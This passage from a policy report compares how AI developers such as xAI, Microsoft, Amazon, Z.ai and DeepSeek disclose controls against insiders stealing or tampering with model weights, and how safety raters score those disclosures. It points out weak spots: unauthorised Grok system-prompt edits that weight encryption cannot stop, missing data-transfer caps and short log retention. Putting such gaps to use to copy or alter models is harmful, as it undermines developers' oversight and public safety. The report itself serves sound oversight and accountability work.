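The framework does not describe screening, training or investigating staff. xAI promises to refuse dangerous requests to its "publicly deployed models", which leaves open what an employee could get from an internal one. A general rule limits "use" of a model to cases where the risks are acceptable, but xAI does not apply it specifically to employees.

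The monitoring is aimed at transfer, although SB 53 also requires a company to describe how it prevents unauthorised modification. In February and May 2025, someone changed the behaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok without altering its weights, by editing its system prompt, the text that the developer places ahead of a user's conversation. xAI called both edits unauthorised. Editing a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone at once. Encrypted weights and alarms on large transfers don't prevent this, because the editor never opens the weight files and changes only a little text.

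This weakness matters more because xAI's framework lists system prompts among its safeguards. xAI uses them to give models "high-priority instructions" that enforce its basic policy on refusing requests, so someone who can quietly edit the prompt might weaken a protection against severe misuse. Two-party control would take little time here, since a second person can read a changed paragraph in a minute, whereas checking research code for a hidden attempt to copy weights can take hours.

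xAI promised review rules after the changes to Grok. More than a year later, its framework does not mention who may edit a system prompt or whether anyone must approve the edit. That doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise, as it could enforce the rules without putting them in this document. But the framework gives no evidence that it kept them. Among the ways it lists of discovering incidents are reports from employees and monitoring of public comments on X, the social network. The second would reveal a bad edit only after users had seen the results.

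xAI has also sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, over trade secrets. Trade secrets can include code and research notes, which may be worth stealing even without a model. The framework's specific protections are for weights and for the reasoning that models produce, which competitors can collect and use to train their own. It contains no comparable rule for internal research documents.

### Microsoft's high-risk models

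Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with a separate OpenAI document, dates from February 2026 and covers the models Microsoft develops itself. It is the clearest of the four on who may access the weights. For high-risk models, Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research teams and to safety and security teams.

Microsoft's rule applies to teams rather than individuals, and the company does not disclose how many employees belong to them, whether every member has access or how long the access lasts. The security team is understandably included, since it has to protect the files and investigate incidents. This also means some of the people who watch for theft could steal the files themselves. A second approval would be especially useful for them, but Microsoft does not mention requiring one.

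For the same models, Microsoft aims for protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". RAND put these attackers in SL3, and Microsoft writes that it uses RAND's levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but it doesn't claim to have reached a particular level. The word "most" may also apply to insiders, in which case Microsoft's aim could exclude those who are hardest to stop.

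This aim applies only to a model that Microsoft rates high risk before adding safeguards. Other advanced models get "robust baseline security protection", which the framework does not describe. Microsoft also does not state in the framework whether it has rated any of its models high risk, so it is unclear whether the rule on access to weights has applied to any model so far.

The strictest measures are Microsoft's plans for models with a critical rating, which it thinks "may emerge in the future". Microsoft expects that such a model "will likely" require tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging, and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. An administrator could not remove this form of egress control by changing a setting. Microsoft's framework mentions no bandwidth limit for high-risk models. Google DeepMind suggested similar workstations in 2024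 but dropped the detail a year later.

Microsoft also simulates attempts to steal the weights, with outside testers "where appropriate". These tests could be good evidence about insiders if the testers started with an employee's access, but the framework does not specify what access they start with. Internal auditors and the board oversee the framework as a whole. The auditors are Microsoft employees but are independent of the team that builds the models.

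Microsoft trains its models on cloud infrastructure that it runs itself, and it claims to protect them at every layer, from the machines up, which would include their weights. But it does not name the Azure controls that apply. OpenAI explained in a 2024 post how Microsoft's Entra ID service checks OpenAI researchers' logins, so the public knows more about how a customer uses these controls than about how Microsoft's own researchers do.

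The framework also doesn't cover models that other companies keep in Microsoft's data centres, unless Microsoft substantially retrains them. It therefore doesn't apply to an Azure technician who works near servers running Claude. Anthropic says it extends its own protections to those data centres, but Microsoft makes no matching promise about its staff in this framework.

### Amazon's appendix on company-wide security

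Amazon discloses far more than the other three. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework is undated but appears to be from early 2025. The appendix describes security across the company and in Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Amazon says it protects its own frontier models with several of these measures, including AWS features it also offers customers. These measures protect models better against theft by some insiders than by others.

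Data-centre technicians have physical access to the machines, but Amazon says the people who build and run its data centres have no access to the software on those machines. Employees who don't normally work at a data centre must give a reason for each visit and get temporary permission. Cameras and other systems record physical access, and Amazon keeps the records for at least ten years. No other developer discussed so far has published a figure for how long it keeps access records.

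Amazon's Nitro servers, which came up in the dispute over Claude, are meant to give the company's operators no way to reach a model through the cloud software. Amazon uses these servers when it trains and runs its own models in AWS. For some other services, operators can still get emergency access after checks. Amazon logs everything they do and sets alarms on certain sensitive actions.

Nitro is designed to protect customers' data from the cloud operator, not from the customer's own staff. The team that trains Amazon's models is much like an AWS customer, so Nitro is not designed to keep out its **AI researchers**. To work with the model, a researcher needs to belong to the right "Critical Permission Group", use a computer that Amazon manages and log in with a hardware token. Amazon audits these groups regularly and tries to keep them as small as possible, but has not published their size.

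Amazon encrypts model data, including "local, temporary copies" that staff make for experiments. This protects the data if a disk is lost, but it does much less against the researcher who made the copy, because she needs to be able to read it. If "local" includes laptops, these copies would pose the problem raised in FAR.AI's talk, although Amazon may mean copies on the training machines.

Amazon's network logs are probably the best chance of catching an insider who steals a model. They record which machines exchange data, in enough detail that a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes should stand out. Amazon also uses intrusion-detection software on the accounts where it develops frontier models, and it isolates the training network. It does not mention a cap on how much data may leave, so these measures might reveal a theft without slowing it down.

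Amazon has two-person rules for every change to its software code and for "more sensitive operations" in general. Copying an unreleased model would seem to qualify, but Amazon does not list it as an example. Google also has the technology for two-party approval but has not said that it uses this for model weights.

Amazon wants to prevent unauthorised access to both weights and the guardrails around a model, which someone could remove or bypass. If the guardrails are in ordinary software, the rule on code means that an engineer would need a colleague's approval to switch them off by changing the code. xAI's framework has no equivalent rule for its system prompts.

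Amazon also describes the most developed insider-risk program of the four. The company runs background checks where local law allows and watches for unusual access to sensitive material, such as code repositories, wiki pages and design documents. A security team follows up. This kind of monitoring could catch someone like Linwei Ding, who took documents from Google but no model weights. When it wrote the framework, Amazon said its insider-threat team and others were still building new ways to track attempts to get around the security of AI models.

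The companies say much less about staff use of their models. Amazon's main promise is not to deploy a dangerous model publicly without safeguards, which does not cover an employee using one before release.

Outsiders have examined parts of Amazon's cloud, including the Nitro design, which NCC Group reviewed, but Amazon cites no outside test of whether its researchers could remove a model. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* promotes a newer service, Bedrock Mantle, for its "protection for model weights". AWS offers finished models to customers through Bedrock, so that protection may cover Amazon's released models, but we can infer little from it about models still in development.

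Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) responds to a voluntary international questionnaire, which included questions about how companies limit access to unreleased weights and whether they have a program to detect insider threats. Amazon answered with two sentences that praised its security in general and referred readers to the framework and its appendix, although it could have answered yes to the second question.

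Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, but it appears not to have published a later version. According to National Law Review, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks annually. This requirement applies to Amazon only if it has trained a model above the law's computing threshold.

### The four frameworks compared

The table covers only what the companies put in their frameworks. "Stated" means a company describes a control as operating or currently required, and "planned" means it expects to add one.

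| | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of framework | April 2026 | June 2026 | February 2026 | Undated, apparently early 2025 |
| Who may reach unreleased weights | Not stated; "heightened" controls for high-risk models | Stated only as access by role | Stated for high-risk models: core research, safety and security teams | Stated: members of permission groups |
| Two-party control over weights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for weights; stated for code and "more sensitive operations" |
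| Logging or monitoring around weights | Not stated | Stated: real-time monitoring of transfers | Planned: enhanced logging for critical models | Stated: network logs and intrusion detection |
| Insider-risk program | Not stated, though the baseline covers internal attackers | Not stated, though the Security Goal covers insiders | Not stated, though protection of high-risk models covers insiders | Stated: background checks, monitoring and follow-up |
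| Staff use of models | Stated: risk assessments. Planned: analysis of internal use | Not stated specifically | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outside check on insider controls | Not stated | SOC 2 evaluations stated; scope not stated | Outside theft tests stated "where appropriate"; insider testing not stated | Not stated; outside reviews cover cloud design |

### Why the disclosures are so short

Security is a fair reason for withholding some details. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that laws on frontier AI often let companies publish their safety protocols in redacted form. It would help a thief to know how much data can leave before an alarm goes off, or which employees can approve a copy. But an attacker gains little from learning that a second approval exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed theirs, and Amazon openly describes its two-person rule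 for code. Security therefore explains why a company would withhold alarm thresholds much better than it explains why one would not say whether it requires a second approval.

Weak legal obligations explain more of the missing detail about insider access. In its change log, Microsoft attributes its 2026 revision to the EU Code and the new laws in California and New York. The listed changes include new risks to track, a different scope and a new schedule for repeating its deeper tests. None of them adds detail on who can access the model weights, because none of those texts requires Microsoft to publish it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern across the industry. Meta, xAI and the three largest developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some of these still lacked independent audits or clear authority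 over decisions.

Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed the Code, so they owe the EU's AI Office a full account of the security measures on any model the Code covers. The Office should therefore know more about these three companies than the public does. Meta did not sign, which makes its public documents relatively more important, but their phrase "heightened access controls" gives little detail.

Weak controls explain more of the brevity at some companies than at others. Amazon and Microsoft have run large security operations for years, so they probably have approval rules for their most valuable files. It is less clear whether they impose those rules on researchers who need to work quickly. For xAI, there is some direct evidence of weakness. If the company is right that both changes to Grok's instructions were unauthorised, someone was able to alter a public product without permission, and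 someone was able to do it again three months later. Meta is the hardest to judge, because its plans to give some models away reduce what it has to protect, but its stronger closed models have already met its own test for tighter access.

The US government may ask for more than any of these companies has volunteered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes reported terms for a 30-day government review of new models. During the review, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it. The rules are not public, and even companies that release open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

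## What Chinese developers disclose

Meta publishes the weights of some of its models, and China's leading developers do so more routinely. DeepSeek, Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), Moonshot AI and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) have all released capable models this way. Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, which may partly explain why these companies disclose so little about insiders. That explanation applies only to models they have already released.

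### What open release leaves to protect

An open model needs the same protection as a closed one until its developer publishes it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An employee who leaked the weights during the first stage would have defeated the purpose of the staged release.

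Z.ai wrote this framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework recommends that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", such as a dangerous level of skill at cyberattacks. A company that followed this advice could end up with an unreleased model that, like the most capable models at Anthropic and OpenAI, is worth stealing because outsiders can't download it.

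The framework also gives developers a reason to build more dangerous versions of their models than the ones they publish. Outsiders can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try this themselves before release to find out the worst the model could do. This leaves a dangerous model on the company's servers. Outsiders could make something similar from the published weights, but Tse and colleagues point out that retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. An insider who sold a copy of the test version would save the buyer that work. The framework also calls for auditors to have full access to the weights, which increases the number of people who could copy them.

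Tampering is as serious a risk here as with Meta's open models, but publishing a model's weights weakens the case for strict rules on how staff use it, because anyone with enough hardware can then remove the safeguards from their own copy. Before release, though, staff have access that outsiders don't. Publishing the weights also doesn't protect the company's own chatbot, whose instructions an insider could edit, as happened with Grok.

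Tse and colleagues list four groups who might misuse an open model, from ordinary users to well-resourced teams, but do not include the developer's own staff. The document is a companion to a more general framework, so staff access may have been outside its scope.

### Z.ai's answers about its own staff

Z.ai gave its most specific answers about staff use in a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety. In the 2026 edition, Z.ai said it requires the following before many of its staff can use a frontier model:

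- safeguards against misuse, including for biological and cyber risks, that operate while the model is running
- logs of everything that staff type and the model answers, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity
- live monitoring that can automatically edit or replace suspicious outputs

Z.ai reported monitoring "all internal model interactions" by ticking an option that the institute had written. The institute published the answers without testing the controls, so Z.ai's answer doesn't establish that this monitoring takes place. If the answer is accurate, Z.ai's coverage is broader than that of Anthropic, which has acknowledged that its monitoring misses some staff use.

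Thirty days is also a short minimum for keeping logs. In the OpenAI bugging case, the engineer allegedly asked an internal tool his first question 44 days before staff found the recorder. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of that evidence.

In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a year earlier, Zhipu also said that it restricted access to "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow even dangerous instructions. Staff had to apply with a legitimate research need, and their access was temporary. Z.ai did not select this control in 2026, although it is the one most relevant to an employee who wants help with an attack. The company may have dropped the rule or stopped keeping such models, or whoever filled in the form may have missed the box. Neither edition explains the change.

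In both years, Z.ai said its risk management was less strict for internal use than for public release. None of the three questions about internal use were about copying weights, so the answers don't show who at Z.ai can copy them or who has to approve it.

### What the institute found at DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the 2026 questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute also searched public material up to 3 June 2026 for plans to monitor and control models in internal use. It found none from either company, and none from Z.ai beyond its questionnaire answers. It also found none from two developers outside China, xAI and the French company Mistral.

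This search did not cover Moonshot or MiniMax, another Chinese developer, because neither is among the nine companies in the institute's index. It also concerned only how companies supervise internal use, so a model report or stock-exchange filing may still describe rules for reading unreleased weights. The search is reasonable evidence that the companies it covered have not published a plan for supervising staff use, but much weaker evidence about weight security.

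The institute also found no published whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and notes that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. A DeepSeek engineer who reported a manager for bypassing an access rule would therefore have less protection than employees covered by California's SB 53, although that law's coverage is narrow.

These companies also have not signed the EU Code of Practice, which commits its signatories to giving the EU's AI Office a detailed account of their security.

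### The commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies have made most of their safety promises collectively. In December 2024, 17 of them signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but not Moonshot.

The text mentions neither model weights nor insiders. In its closest provision, signatories promise to encrypt "operational data" and control access to it, to protect business secrets, users' privacy and the files that users upload. The provision is mainly about information that passes through a service, though a company could read it as covering weights, since an unreleased model is a business secret. Nothing in it requires a company to limit which of its engineers can access a model.

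Two other promises could help indirectly. Signatories promise to detect training data poisoning, which might expose an employee who tampers with a model that way. They also promise regular penetration tests of their infrastructure, without specifying whether the testers should start with an employee's access.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two share much of their language. Singer finds the Chinese text more thorough on data and infrastructure, while the Seoul text concentrates on setting limits for dangerous capabilities. The Seoul text is stronger on insiders, because its signatories also commit to investing in safeguards against insider threats to unreleased weights.

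Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign in Seoul. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 along with two American companies, raising the number of signatories from 16 to 20 (MLex, 2025). The number was still 20 that September, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from CAICT, a Chinese government think tank. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had therefore not made the promise about insiders by then, at least not in this form.

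The Chinese commitments have since gained signatories. CAICT, which drafted them, counted 22 by January 2026 but does not name the new ones, so Moonshot could be among them. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, published its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which builds on the earlier text. It adds promises on international cooperation and on preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk fields. The data provision is almost unchanged, and the framework still does not mention model weights or insiders.

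Also in July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of how they were keeping the commitments. CAICT says the topics include safety teams, risk management, red-team methods and emergency response. Its summary doesn't mention staff access to models, though individual entries might. CAICT suggests that sandbox trials and work with third parties could help verify companies' disclosures, which implies that outsiders have not yet checked the examples.

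CAICT advises companies to use least-privilege access and multi-factor logins for the cloud systems that run AI, both of which would make insider misuse harder. It also recommends security training and closer monitoring for people who label training data, mainly to make their labels more accurate. Anthropic's trouble with contractors suggests that such monitoring could also help guard against insider misuse.

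### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory (a research institute) and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and the second in July 2026. The framework is the closest Chinese counterpart to American developers' safety frameworks. It defines "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes.

According to Tse and colleagues, many measures for yellow-line models in the framework's second version depend on control over customers, such as checking their identities and filtering their prompts and the model's responses. The version's governance section covers risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability inside the company. An effective review board could examine insider access if the company asked it to. Tse and colleagues do not describe the framework's provisions on weight security.

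The laboratory has used the framework to test models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assessed models in seven areas of risk. The 2026 update, which has the same title, covers five, including autonomous cyberattacks. Both reports assess what models can do and how they behave, so the results give little information about who can copy the models.

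It is less clear whether any leading developer has adopted the framework as policy. A Tsinghua University web page listing the 2025 report says "international AI safety institutions" have adopted it, but names none. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had not yet published an official safety framework. Z.ai's work on the open-weight companion, published that November, suggests it takes the approach seriously. But the companion makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to following them.

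### Rules that come from the state

Voluntary commitments are less distinct from official policy in China than in the United States. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments. Singer notes that earlier pledges from the alliance foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments may therefore matter more than their voluntary status suggests, but a rule based on them would need new provisions to cover insiders.

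China's binding rules mostly cover AI systems available to the public. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and says it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems. By this description, a model that only employees use would not need to be registered, even if it were dangerous.

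Enforcement has had a similar focus. According to a summary by the law firm Merits & Tree, China's internet regulator acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a 2026 campaign. The regulator praised Alibaba for blocking keywords, Zhipu for a model that reviews content, and MiniMax for stopping users who tried to write viruses. It also said DeepSeek had built anomaly detection into its data collection and preparation. That measure might catch an employee who poisons training data, but the regulator presented it as part of a campaign against AI abuse by the public and online services.

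### Passports and travel

The best-known controls on Chinese AI staff restrict their travel. In March 2025, news outlets reported that DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. NDTV wrote that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding those of key staff, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave China without approval. According to dev.ua, the aim was to prevent leaks of information that might count as trade secrets or even state secrets.

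The reports differ on who imposed the limits. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes them to the Chinese government. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it is unclear whether they came from the company or the authorities. It adds that officials in Zhejiang, the province where High-Flyer is based, were screening potential investors before they could meet management. Most of this coverage relies on one article in The Information, a technology publication, so its repetition by other outlets adds little confirmation.

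In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that the travel restrictions had spread to other private companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which relies on Bloomberg, calls the restrictions informal and says top engineers and researchers were being asked to hand their passports to their employers. Information Age, also drawing on Bloomberg, says founders and executives were affected too. The authorities reportedly chose people by how important their work was to the country, rather than by seniority alone. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and did not say how widely the restrictions might apply. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Information Age's request for comment.

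If the reports are accurate, these travel limits make it harder for a researcher to pass on what she has memorised to a competitor abroad, especially one that wants to hire her. Most access controls do not address that risk. A similar limit might also have hindered Linwei Ding, who spent months in China working for another company while Google still employed him.

The same travel limit would do little to protect a model. Without leaving the country, an employee could send the weights abroad over a network, sell them to a domestic rival, or use an unreleased model to plan an attack. The press accounts don't show how strong the server controls are at companies that hold their engineers' passports.

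## How outside raters and security analysts judge the disclosures

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, the source of Z.ai's answers about its staff, is part of a project that gives AI companies letter grades for safety. Other organisations also score or compare the companies. Most raters work from published documents, and security is a small part of what they look for, so a good grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company protects its model weights well.

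### The AI Safety Index

For the latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as current harms and governance. The experts used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much an indicator counted within its domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

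| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | July 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ or lower |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D+ or lower |
| Meta | D+ | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D | F | D+ or lower |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | F | D | D | D+ or lower |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | Not graded |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

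Anthropic has had the highest grade in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, though OpenAI tied with it once. Anthropic scored 2.64 in July 2025, when the institute graded seven companies, and 2.66 a year later. A one-step difference between letter grades means little, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the latest index's main table and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but a C+ elsewhere in the index. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

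None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its weights. The institute says it can't assess this because companies rarely disclose enough. Security can still affect a grade through "risk treatment", one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. If an expert weighted those four equally, risk treatment would make up about 4 percent of the overall grade, and it also covers safeguards unrelated to insiders. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Google DeepMind got credit for matching capabilities to RAND's security levels.

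Another indicator covers internal use, but it concerns catching a misbehaving model rather than a misbehaving employee. More relevantly, the experts found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests relate to internal use. OpenAI indicated that its staff had used the model broadly for a period before outside testing finished.

The questionnaire gives the experts evidence they could not find in public documents. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the answers from five companies "critical new information". But the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

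### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, uses a narrower and more transparent method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only the frameworks, rating those of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent, and gives the reasoning behind every score. It adapts the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". The latest revision is from March 2026, so it does not cover the newer frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also leaves out version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

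Two items in a company's score cover security. One covers the security measures the company describes, including access controls and insider programs. It makes up 35 percent of half of one of four equally weighted dimensions, or 4.4 percent of the total. The other covers whether the company sets a security target for each level of danger, and the same kind of calculation puts it at 1.7 percent. Together they make up about 6 percent of the score, and neither has a separate criterion for insiders.

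| Company | Total score | Security targets | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 5% | 40% |
| Meta | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 63% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 49% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 74% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's disclosures have opposite weaknesses, which a single security score would not have shown. Google DeepMind gets credit for adopting RAND's security levels as targets but describes few of the measures that would meet them. OpenAI lists measures without saying how strong an attacker they should stop.

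Amazon scores highest on measures, at 74 percent, because its appendix describes its security in detail, down to the encryption standards. But encryption does little against a researcher with approved access, so the score is weak evidence of protection against insiders. It adds only about 3 points to Amazon's total of 18.

SaferAI drew on all of a company's public documents for its first ratings, in October 2024, but by July 2025 it was using the 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic's score fell between the two editions, partly because the company had narrowed its promise about insiders in May 2025. Insider access can therefore affect a rating even though it has no criterion of its own.

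### AI Lab Watch, METR and a ranking from 2023

Until September 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that used any available public information to score seven companies on their safety work. To score well on security, a company had to be preparing to protect its weights and code from top-priority operations by the most capable institutions by the time AI greatly speeds up research. That level of protection is roughly RAND's SL5. The best security score was 5 percent, the next was 3 percent, and the other five companies got zero. A company that could stop every rogue employee but not a determined intelligence service might still score close to zero. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorsed the words more than the numbers.

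Stein-Perlman's written judgements are more useful here. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* covers companies that could no longer argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and so relied on safeguards to make their case for safety. In it, Stein-Perlman criticises Anthropic for excluding many insiders, finds nothing substantive from OpenAI on security, and guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. Stein-Perlman also reports that Google DeepMind said it had implemented the SL2 security its framework recommended, a claim that does not appear in the framework itself. Stein-Perlman finds this claim credible but unsupported, and considers SL2 too weak for the models of the time.

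*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, puts most developers at security level (SL) 2 to 3 on RAND's scale. The scale covers insiders only from SL3 upwards, so this rating does not show whether most developers protect against them.

METR's comparison of safety policies records whether each policy contains an element and quotes the passage, without grading or weighting, so Amazon's pages on security and two sentences from xAI both count as "present". Only Naver, a Korean company, has nothing on securing model weights. The quotations are more informative than the count. For instance, Cohere, a smaller developer, says it gives staff access only when they need it and restricts unreleased weights even more tightly.

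The quotations also preserve wording that companies later dropped. In December 2025, METR quoted Meta's framework as allowing only "a small number of experts" access to a critical-risk model and only "a core research team" access to a high-risk one. In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises only "heightened access controls". Someone scoring the new text alone would find it vague but not know that Meta had once been more specific. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success, but readers can check its quotations.

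The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, made the oldest assessment in the run-up to the British AI summit in November 2023. It compared the policies that companies had published at the government's request. According to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, Anthropic did best on "responsible capability scaling", which covers how a company tightens its safeguards as its models improve. The government asked separately about securing model weights, so the ranking is not evidence of who could access them.

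### How two raters would score the same control

Anthropic's two-party control is one of the most specific insider controls any developer has published. Stelling and colleagues would give it no credit because Anthropic describes it in a separate report and a non-binding list of plans, rather than in the policy they scored.

If Anthropic copied the procedure into that policy, SaferAI might raise Anthropic's score for how precisely it defines its security measures from 50 to 75 percent. That criterion appears to make up 60 percent of the score for security measures, which would then rise from 40 to 55 percent. Security measures are worth 4.4 percent of the total, so Anthropic would gain about 0.7 points out of 100 without changing its systems.

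An expert grading for the Future of Life Institute could consider the control no matter where Anthropic had described it, but no indicator covers it. If the control led one of five experts to raise Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from B- to B, the domain average would rise by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, from 2.66 to 2.67.

The results differ because SaferAI scores the precision of a formal commitment, while the institute asks for an expert's judgement of a whole domain. Requiring a second person to approve a request is one of the strongest known defences against a lone insider, but it barely affects the total score under either system. Neither rater could tell whether the second person reads the request before approving it, and both scores would stay the same if Anthropic stopped using the control without disclosing it.

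### Good documents and good security

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give too low a score to a company with strong security and a short framework, and too high a score to one that breaks detailed promises. They cite xAI as an example, because it released its Grok 4 model without a report on the model's tests after committing to share such results. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index also saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

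G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 24 percent overall, ahead of Google DeepMind's 20, and had the highest score for qualitative security targets. Its results show how much a well-written framework can raise a company's score. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and a document that follows a rater's advice will naturally do well by that rater's criteria. This doesn't make the framework bad, but few security specialists would conclude from it that G42's data centres are safer than Google's.

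Google DeepMind objected to this kind of result in July 2025, saying that the latest ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account and that its approach to safety and security went well beyond what they captured. The complaint is partly fair, but a company can hardly expect credit for its general security controls if it doesn't say which of them protect its models.

Scoring documents is still useful because California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague, and raters can counter that by marking down wording such as "may" and "as appropriate". The scores are best read as a measure of how much a company has publicly committed to. SaferAI's scale confuses this by describing a 75 percent score as one where "implementation appears thorough", although its researchers saw only the text.

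Few outsiders have seen more than the published disclosures. METR has tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, separately from its comparison of policies. The LessWrong dispute over cloud providers ended partly because neither side had public evidence about the machines involved.

### Would more disclosure help attackers?

Companies often respond to requests for detail by pointing out that attackers also read their publications. That is a good reason to withhold alarm thresholds or unfixed weaknesses, but a weaker reason to withhold the access procedure. Insiders who request access to the weights learn the procedure by using it, so keeping it secret hides it only from outsiders.

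An outsider who wants to recruit or blackmail an employee could use some of this information, which is why the names of approvers should stay private. Other facts would be of little use even to a recruiter:

| Fact | Why it matters | What the seven American developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one person can open unreleased weights alone | Shows whether a lone insider could act | Anthropic and OpenAI describe a second approval |
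| Whether exceptions exist, and how many | Shows how far the rule applies | Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge exceptions but give no number |
| Roughly how many people can request access | Shows how many employees the company has to trust | No figures |
| Who audits the access rules, how often and on which systems | Shows whether anyone outside has checked | Several mention audits, mostly without naming the auditor or the systems |
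| Whether hired testers start with an employee's access | Shows whether the tests cover insiders | Not stated |
| How long access logs last | Shows how far back an investigator could look | Amazon keeps data-centre entry records for at least ten years |

The number of people with access is the hardest detail to disclose safely. If a company announced that exactly 14 people could copy its best model, a foreign intelligence service would know how few potential targets there were. A range such as "fewer than 100" would reveal much less and still let outsiders compare the company with RAND's limits.

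In August 2026, Anthropic redacted the caveats to six of its weight-security controls. Naming those controls would point an attacker towards the weaker ones, but giving only the number does not. If Anthropic published this number in each report, outsiders could see whether it was falling. A company could lower the number by relabelling an exception as a normal procedure, so an auditor would need to check how the company defines an exception.

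An auditor could also review material that a company can't publish. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* suggested that Anthropic show its internal policy for reporting violations to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on it. The same arrangement would work for access rules. The value of such an opinion depends on what the auditor examines, and the audits that developers already cite cover less than their names suggest.

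### What certificates and hired attackers can establish

Several developers cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common forms of outside assurance. For a SOC 2 report, a company describes a system and its controls, and an independent auditor tests them against general criteria. In the Type II version, the tests cover a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification means an auditor found a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. The standard's list of possible controls includes staff screening and limits on privileged access, but a company may leave out controls if it can justify doing so.

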